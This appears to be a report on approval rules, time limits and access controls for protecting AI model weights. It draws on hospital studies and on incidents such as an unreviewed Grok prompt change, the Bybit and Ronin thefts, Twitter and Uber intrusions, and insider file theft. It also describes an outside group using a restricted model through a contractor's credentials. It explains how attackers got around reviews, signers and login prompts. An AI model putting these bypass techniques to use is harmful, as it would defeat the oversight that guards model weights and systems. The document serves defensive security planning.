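Developers of coding agents face the same problem on a smaller scale. An agent may ask its user for permission before it runs a command or edits a file, and users may accept nearly every request. Careful users would do this too, because most of what an agent proposes is harmless and serves the task they gave it, so a high acceptance rate doesn't by itself show that users aren't reading the requests.

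Suppose an approver receives 1,000 requests, of which 19 contain honest mistakes and one is an attempted theft. A perfect approver accepts 98% of them, and an approver who reads nothing accepts 100%. Their approval rates are hard to tell apart, even though only the perfect approver stops the theft. If software catches the 19 mistakes before they reach a person, the perfect approver's rate rises to 99.9%, so a better system can have a higher approval rate.

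Unannounced tests with bad requests can show whether approvers read what they approve. Decision times can help too. An approver who takes eight seconds over a routine copy is probably reading the requests if an unfamiliar destination takes them ten minutes, and probably isn't if that also takes eight seconds.

A high approval rate is still a warning sign. People who refuse only one request in a thousand spend most of their effort confirming what was already fine, and they have little reason to expect the next request to be different. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that nurses come to treat double-checking as routine and become less vigilant. The remedy is to send people fewer harmless requests. For example, an agent confined to a sealed test environment can run most commands without approval, because it can't damage anything outside. The user then sees a request only when the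 agent tries to reach something outside that environment.

### The cost in time

Westbrook and colleagues found that a double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Optional checks were associated with eight fewer errors per 100 doses. If the checks caused the whole difference, each error avoided took about 80 minutes of checking. Required checks took the same time and had no measurable benefit.

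Approving access to weights might also take about 6.4 minutes if the approver opens the ticket and looks up the destination. At that rate, 100 requests a week would take nearly 11 hours, or about two hours for each of five approvers. If AI agents tripled the number of requests, each approver would spend more than six hours a week on them. A developer that wants careful approvals has to plan for this time or reduce the number of requests.

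The requester's wait can be much longer than the approver's work. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes took about 20% longer than comparable ones to go from first human review to completion. The number of review rounds did not increase, which suggests that the changes were waiting for reviewers rather than going back for more repairs. Late in the study, waits shortened for many changes because the company began letting AI tools approve some of them in place of people.

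Long waits also weaken security, because a researcher who has to wait half a day for each grant will ask for a longer or broader one next time. A developer should therefore measure waiting times alongside approval quality. If requests regularly wait for hours, the developer can shorten the wait by moving routine work into reviewed programs. Adding approvers could also shorten it, but would give a thief more people to recruit from.

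### Designing for independent attention

The hospital results give the strongest reason to make approvals independent, and they suggest that the software has to enforce that independence. For example, it could first show the approver only the ticket and the requester's name, and require him to enter the model, destination and duration he would expect. An approver who can't do this doesn't know enough about the work to approve the request. Once he has entered his answers, the software would reveal the actual request and highlight any difference.

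This would take longer than clicking a button and would be impractical for dozens of requests a day, but it could work for the few exports of full weights that a developer makes each month. For other sensitive requests, the 2022 experiment by Braz and colleagues suggests the quicker step of asking the approver directly whether the request could be an attempt to take the weights. A long checklist is probably not worth the approver's time, because neither checklist in the experiment helped significantly.

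Zhao and colleagues likewise recommend that hospitals reserve independent checks for higher-risk situations and provide the staff and time to do them. Westbrook's findings on optional checks support this, since people seem to check better when they see a reason to. But a developer shouldn't let requesters decide whether they need a check, as the hospital let its nurses do, because a thief, unlike a nurse who doubts her own calculation, wouldn't want one.

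None of these studies measured the effects of removing unused permissions. The case for removing them rests on the earlier calculations, in which the number of eligible people had a large effect. AI developers have not published how many of their employees' permissions go unused, although each could find out by comparing its list of eligible people with its storage logs. If 100 people may request the weights and only 20 have done so in the past year, removing permission from the other 80 would delay almost nobody.

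Shah and colleagues propose a dedicated team that would continuously monitor who has access to which parts of the model's infrastructure and how each person uses it, looking for both access it can remove and unusual behavior. Such a team could also produce some of the missing evidence by recording how many people ask for a removed permission back, and how soon. If hardly anyone asks, people had more permissions than they needed, but if many ask within a week, the team has removed too many and approvers will have to handle the extra requests.

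## Incidents: how approvals and time limits have failed

Experiments test approvers with planted mistakes, whereas a real attacker looks for the weakest part of the system and keeps trying until it fails. Public cases can therefore reveal ways around approval that no hospital or code-review study would find. None of the cases here is a confirmed theft of model weights. Two involve cryptocurrency companies that required several signatures to move large sums, and the others involve internal tools, confidential documents and unauthorized use of a restricted model.

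### A review that someone went around

A system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone changed the system prompt of Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, to make it give a specific response on a political topic. Grok then began making statements about alleged violence against white people in South Africa. In a statement reproduced by VentureBeat, xAI wrote that its review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident".

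The word "circumvented" doesn't specify how it happened. An employee may have had permission to edit the live prompt directly or used a route meant for emergencies. In either case, the system that runs Grok accepted a prompt that no reviewer had approved. The most useful change would be for that system to reject any prompt without a reviewer's signature on the exact text.

xAI reversed the change and promised extra checks on employees' ability to modify the prompt, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025). It also began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change. Publication helps only if the published copy comes automatically from the live system. Otherwise an employee who edits the live prompt leaves the public copy unchanged, and readers see nothing wrong.

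Outside scrutiny, like a review held after emergency access, can help to correct a bad prompt but could not undo a theft of weights. The Decoder (2025) reported that xAI had also blamed an "unauthorized modification" for an incident in February, before the May change. Either the company had not closed the first gap by May or someone had found another.

### Signers who saw a false transaction

Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, kept some of its funds in a "cold wallet", an account whose keys stay offline. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) reports that at least three people had to sign any transfer out of it. On February 21, 2025, staff began a routine transfer to a "warm" wallet. The signers saw an ordinary transfer on their screens, but the transaction they signed gave an attacker control of the cold wallet. The attacker took $1.46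 billion. Major news reports called it the largest cryptocurrency theft ever, according to Communications of the ACM.

The signers had followed the rule. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and the last to sign, gave an account two hours after the theft, which the security company CertiK summarizes. He said all the signers had seen the same altered page, which had the right web address and showed the right destination. The transaction changed on its way to Zhou's Ledger, a separate signing device with its own screen. Zhou said he had not checked the transaction on that screen before he signed.

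The page came from Safe{Wallet}, an outside company that supplies software for collecting signatures. Sygnia, a security firm that investigated the theft, found that the Lazarus hacking group had apparently taken over a Safe developer's computer and inserted malware aimed at Bybit's signers, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine*. The attackers did not need to bribe anyone at Bybit or steal a signer's key.

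More signers looking at the same page would have added little protection. If an attacker controls the page and needs every signer's approval, the theft succeeds only if all n signers skip checking the page against a separate device. If each signer independently makes that check with probability v, the probability that all of them skip it is (1 − v)^n.

| Signers | Nobody compares | Each compares 20% of the time | Each compares 50% of the time |
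|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 51% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 100% | 26% | 1.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 11% | 0.1% |

If nobody compares, ten signers are no safer than three. If each of three signers compares 20% of the time, raising that rate to 50% reduces the risk more than doubling the number of signers. These figures overstate the benefit of extra signers because they treat each signer's mistakes as independent.

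Tying each approval to the exact request does not solve this problem. Bybit's signatures were genuine and matched the transaction that went through, but the signers had read a different one. An AI developer needs to protect what approvers see as well as what they sign. The approver's own device could extract the model and destination from the message it is about to sign and display both in plain words. The device's software should come from a different supplier than the request page's software, because a single compromised supplier could otherwise falsify both displays.

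### Keys that one company could collect

Ronin is a blockchain network (a shared record of transactions kept by many computers) built by the game company Sky Mavis. Its bridge held cryptocurrency that users moved between Ronin and other networks. A withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine computers called validators, according to Ronin's *Community Alert*. On March 23, 2022, an attacker obtained five signatures and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. The loss was $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

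*Back to Building*, Ronin's own account of the theft, describes how the attacker got the fifth signature. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators itself. In November 2021, it asked the Axie DAO, a separate organization that ran one validator, for help distributing free transactions because of heavy traffic. The Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022, the attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, used that access to reach the company's four validators, and then used the old permission to get the Axie DAO's signature.

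The attacker only had to break into Sky Mavis, although the five-of-nine rule appeared to require breaking into several organizations. If the permission had expired automatically at the end of December, the attacker would have been one signature short. This is the clearest case for time limits among the incidents here, because the permission had a known purpose and the attacker used it about three months after that purpose had ended.

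Expiry alone would have left the bridge fragile, because the attacker would have needed only one more validator. Sky Mavis increased the number of validators to 11, with a target of 21 within three months and more than 100 eventually. Adding validators helps if different organizations run them and the number of required signatures also rises. If a withdrawal needed 11 signatures out of 21, an attacker who controlled Sky Mavis's four validators would need seven more. If it still needed only five, the attacker would need just one more and would have more validators to target.

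Sky Mavis also had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it did not discover the theft until March 29, six days later. The bridge had required approval from several machines, but no person had to review a transfer, even an exceptional one. Sky Mavis promised that future withdrawals of this size would require human involvement.

An AI developer could make the same mistake if two approvers' accounts depend on one administrator, or if an approver delegates the role to someone else during a vacation and forgets to end the arrangement. Delegated permission to approve requests needs an end date, just as access to the files does.

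### Stolen logins and a prompt that kept returning

On July 15, 2020, hackers phoned Twitter employees and claimed to be from the company's IT department. Four employees gave the callers their login details, according to FX News Group's *Investigation into Twitter hack targeting crypto firms*. The hackers then took over the accounts of several cryptocurrency companies and of public figures such as Barack Obama and Jeff Bezos. They used the accounts to ask followers for bitcoin and stole more than $118,000.

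The New York State Department of Financial Services (DFS), which regulates financial companies in the state, investigated the Twitter hack. It was "surprising how easily the Hackers were able to penetrate Twitter’s network", DFS wrote, as quoted in Law Street Media's *N.Y. Department of Financial Services Releases Report On High-Profile Twitter Hack*. The hackers reached internal tools that could be used to take over any user's account. DFS also noted that Twitter seemed unable to stop the attack for several hours.

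The money lost was small compared with the harm the tools could have done. Every employee who can use such a tool is another person hackers can try to trick by phone, so Twitter would have been safer giving fewer people access. Requiring a second person's approval to change a prominent account's login details might also have helped, but less than it seems, because the hackers had four employees' logins. If one of those employees could request a change and another could approve it, the hackers could have done both.

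Two-person approval would have been much stronger if approvers had to use physical security keys, because a caller cannot persuade someone to read out a key that never leaves the device. The caller could still phone the approver and describe an urgent problem, so approvers need a way to contact the requester that doesn't come from the request itself, such as the number in the company directory.

As a wider remedy, DFS proposed that regulators designate large social media companies as "systemically important", according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020). Such oversight might push a company to fix its access rules, but it would not by itself determine who can use a powerful tool.

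In September 2022, an attacker broke into Uber's systems through a contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says that the attacker probably bought the contractor's password after malware infected the contractor's personal device. Each time the attacker tried to log in, the contractor received a request to approve the login. The contractor refused at first, which kept the attacker out, but eventually accepted a request. The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts and gained elevated permissions to internal tools.

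This was a check on the contractor's own identity, not a request for a colleague's approval, but repeated attempts raise the chance of success just as they do for a thief who asks one approver after another. If someone accepts each unwanted prompt with a probability of 5%, the chance that they accept at least one of 20 is 64%. If the system locks the account after three refusals, the chance falls to 14%. The person may also become more likely to accept as the prompts continue, just to make them stop.

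An attacker who knows an employee's password can deliberately trigger a lockout to keep the employee out. Requiring a physical security key for login removes the need for a lockout, because the attacker cannot trigger a prompt that the employee might accept from another location. After a few refused requests to copy weights, the system should block further requests from that account until someone has spoken to the employee.

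Uber reported that the attacker downloaded some internal messages and accessed or downloaded invoice information. It said it had found no changes to its code and had not seen any access to the systems behind its apps or to its databases of sensitive user information. These findings were interim and came from Uber's own investigation. Uber responded by resetting keys, freezing changes to its code and making employees log in again, and it said it was strengthening its login policies.

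Time limits might have stopped the attacker at the second step if the elevated permissions were standing ones, which Uber's statement leaves open.

### An engineer whose job included the files

The attackers at Bybit, Ronin, Twitter and Uber all had to get past a control meant to keep them out. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, already had permission to read confidential files about the company's AI data centers.

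In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. On August 20, Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions because the evidence did not show that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). On September 1, Chhabria sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*.

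Trial evidence showed that Ding took more than 2,000 pages between about May 2022 and April 2023 and uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding therefore took knowledge of how to build and run such systems, but not a trained model.

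The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) describes Google's controls in more detail, though the verdict did not confirm its allegations individually. Google limited access to these trade secrets to employees whose jobs related to them, including Ding. Google also logged file transfers and looked for suspicious ones. Prosecutors alleged that Ding avoided immediate detection by copying text into a note-taking program on his work laptop, converting the notes to PDF files and uploading those.

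Requiring approval to read the files would probably not have stopped Ding. He was an engineer on the data-center software, so a colleague asked whether he needed its design documents would have correctly said yes. Time limits would have done little more, because he could have renewed his access for as long as he had the job. He allegedly uploaded more than 1,000 files in just under a year, or about three a day on average. Someone could easily work at that pace with a series of four-hour grants.

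Narrower roles might have reduced the loss. Prosecutors said Ding's duties included software for graphics processing units, which Google buys from another company, but the stolen files also covered the internal specifications of Google's own chips. If he did not need those specifications for his work, a narrower role would have kept them from him, or a request to open them might have prompted someone to ask why. But the indictment describes him as authorized to access information on the whole data-center system, so Google may have considered broad access normal for the job.

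A rule about exporting files would have worked better against the theft than a rule about reading them. An engineer who needs to read a design document every day rarely needs a copy in a personal account. Google could block uploads from work laptops to personal storage, or require a second person to approve them. Ding might then have photographed his screen, which would have taken longer and been harder to explain if someone saw him. The export rule would also cover employees who are authorized to read the files they steal.

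Google found the full extent of the theft late. According to the indictment, it detected some new uploads in early December 2023, and on December 8 Ding signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his network history and found the earlier uploads only after December 29, when it learned that he had presented himself to investors as the chief executive of a Chinese company. In the meantime, according to the trial evidence, he had downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. A full search on December 8 could have revealed the theft before he made that copy. A company that catches one unauthorized transfer should therefore check all of the employee's transfers before accepting an explanation.

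Prosecutors also alleged in the indictment that another employee, at Ding's request, scanned his badge at a Google office on three days in December 2023 to make it look as though he was at work while he was in China. Nobody has accused that employee of helping to steal files. But someone who will fake a colleague's attendance as a favor may also approve that colleague's access request without asking why he needs it.

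Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reported that Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" in his August ruling. At sentencing he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property", according to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. If the first description is more accurate, the case is more worrying for access controls, because a careful thief would have been harder to catch.

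### xAI's allegations against a former engineer

xAI has made similar allegations against Xuechen Li, a former senior engineer, but no court is known to have found that he stole anything. xAI claims that Li took confidential files after he had accepted a job at OpenAI. According to The Deep Dive's *xAI Seeks Emergency Order to Block Ex-Employee From Starting at OpenAI*, xAI says its routine security monitoring detected the alleged theft on August 11, 2025, and that Li admitted in writing to taking files. Li has denied wrongdoing.

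On September 2, 2025, Judge Rita Lin signed the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), which kept the word "Proposed" from the draft. She found enough evidence to justify temporary measures, which requires less than proving theft. In June 2026, she dismissed xAI's separate lawsuit against OpenAI because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to reveal secrets or that OpenAI's engineers knew he might have done so. According to CNA's *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI*, OpenAI says Li never worked there and it never acquired xAI's secrets. The lawsuit against Li and an FBI investigation were still under way in June 2026, according to heise online's *AI secrets*.

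If xAI's allegations are true, ending Li's access when he resigned could have been too late. An employer usually learns about a new job only when the employee announces it, and a dishonest employee can copy files first. An approver would have had the same problem, since Li was still a trusted engineer. As in Ding's case, controls on moving files to personal storage would not depend on knowing what the employee planned.

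The order also shows how difficult it is to recover a copy. A company can remove an employee's access in seconds, but it needs a court and the employee's cooperation to get back files he has already taken. Li had three business days to hand over his personal devices and online accounts for an examination of up to 14 days, and he had to list every place where he had stored xAI's confidential information. The judge barred him from working on generative AI for any competitor until xAI confirmed that the information was gone. She also set a schedule for arguments over whether his right against self-incrimination allowed him to refuse parts of the order.

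### A contractor's access to Claude Mythos Preview

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Anthropic limited access to selected partners and vendors, in controlled environments. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since.

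According to SiliconANGLE (2026), Bloomberg relied on one person familiar with the matter and on documentation, and screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group reportedly got in with the credentials of a member who worked for an Anthropic contractor. Fortune (2026) adds that the group guessed the model's location from leaked information about Anthropic's practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks.

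Anthropic first said only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a vendor's environment. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had no evidence that the access had affected its core systems or gone beyond that environment. According to a later bulletin from California's state cybersecurity center, Cal-CSIC's *Anthropic Claude Mythos* (2026), Anthropic reported that the unauthorized access had been revoked. This in effect confirms that outsiders had access, but not Bloomberg's account of how they got it. Nothing in these reports suggests that anyone copied the weights.

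If Bloomberg's account is right, a group used access that had been legitimately given to a contractor. A hidden location offers no protection once someone guesses it, so the model's servers should have checked each user. Anthropic could tie a contractor's access to a named person and a registered device, and approve each person itself instead of leaving approval to the vendor. A short time limit would have helped only if someone had to check at each renewal that the evaluation was still going on.

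Activity outside a contractor's assignment is another warning sign. An evaluator hired to run security tests should mostly be running them, and the group reportedly used the model for other things. Anthropic could have compared each contractor's activity with the agreed work, although contractors with broad assignments would be harder to check.

### Why public cases cannot give a failure rate

These cases show how approvals and time limits fail, but not how often. Suppose one company's approval rule stops 95 of 100 attempted thefts, while another company's rule stops none of five. Both companies would have five thefts to report, so readers who hear only about the thefts would judge the two rules equally bad.

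Refusals that stop an attack rarely become news. If Uber's contractor had kept refusing the login requests, the company would have had no reason to publish a statement, and the contractor might not have reported the requests. An approver who turns down a thief's request may think a colleague filled in the form incorrectly, in which case the company has no record that its rule prevented a theft.

The cases also became public for reasons that have little to do with how common each failure is. Millions of people could see Grok's answers and the hijacked Twitter accounts. The attacker at Uber announced himself in a company-wide chat. Bybit and Ronin had lost large sums, and blockchains record transfers publicly. The Ding and Li cases appear in court records, and the press reported the use of Mythos. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place, so the developer may never notice.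 The public record therefore omits both the thefts that the rules prevented and those that went undiscovered, and nobody knows which group is larger.

Cryptocurrency thefts are probably overrepresented in this record for the same reason. People who steal cryptocurrency attack approval systems directly because they profit immediately, whereas someone who steals a model still needs computing power to run it. Bybit and Ronin are good evidence that capable attackers can defeat multi-party approval, but they provide little evidence of how many would try to do so at an AI developer.

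Judging which change would have mattered also involves hindsight. Even if the Axie DAO's permission had expired, the attacker would still have been inside Sky Mavis's systems and might have found another way to get a fifth signature. The remedies in the table would have closed the route the attacker used, or is alleged to have used, but the theft might still have succeeded.

| Failure | Case | Basis for the account | Remedy |
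|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changed a prompt without the required review | Grok, 2025 | xAI's statement | Make the live system reject any text that a reviewer has not signed |
| Signers saw a false transaction | Bybit, 2025 | Technical analyses and the chief executive's account | Check the transaction on a separate device with different software |
| One company held four of the five signatures needed | Ronin, 2022 | Sky Mavis's own account | Spread the required approvals across separately run organizations |
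| A temporary permission stayed in force | Ronin, 2022 | Sky Mavis's own account | Give every delegated permission an automatic end date |
| Stolen logins opened powerful tools | Twitter, 2020 | State regulator's investigation | Limit who has the tools and require physical security keys |
| A contractor accepted a repeated login prompt | Uber, 2022 | Uber's interim statement | Use physical security keys, or stop the prompts after a few refusals |
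| An engineer copied files that his job let him read | Google, 2022–2023 | Trade-secret convictions, with details from the indictment | Block transfers to personal storage or require approval for them |
| An engineer allegedly took files before changing jobs | xAI, 2025 | xAI's allegations, which Li denies | The same control on transfers, if the allegations are true |
| Outsiders used a restricted model through a contractor | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Press reports, and Anthropic's report that the access was revoked | Tie access to named people and registered devices, and recheck the need at each renewal |
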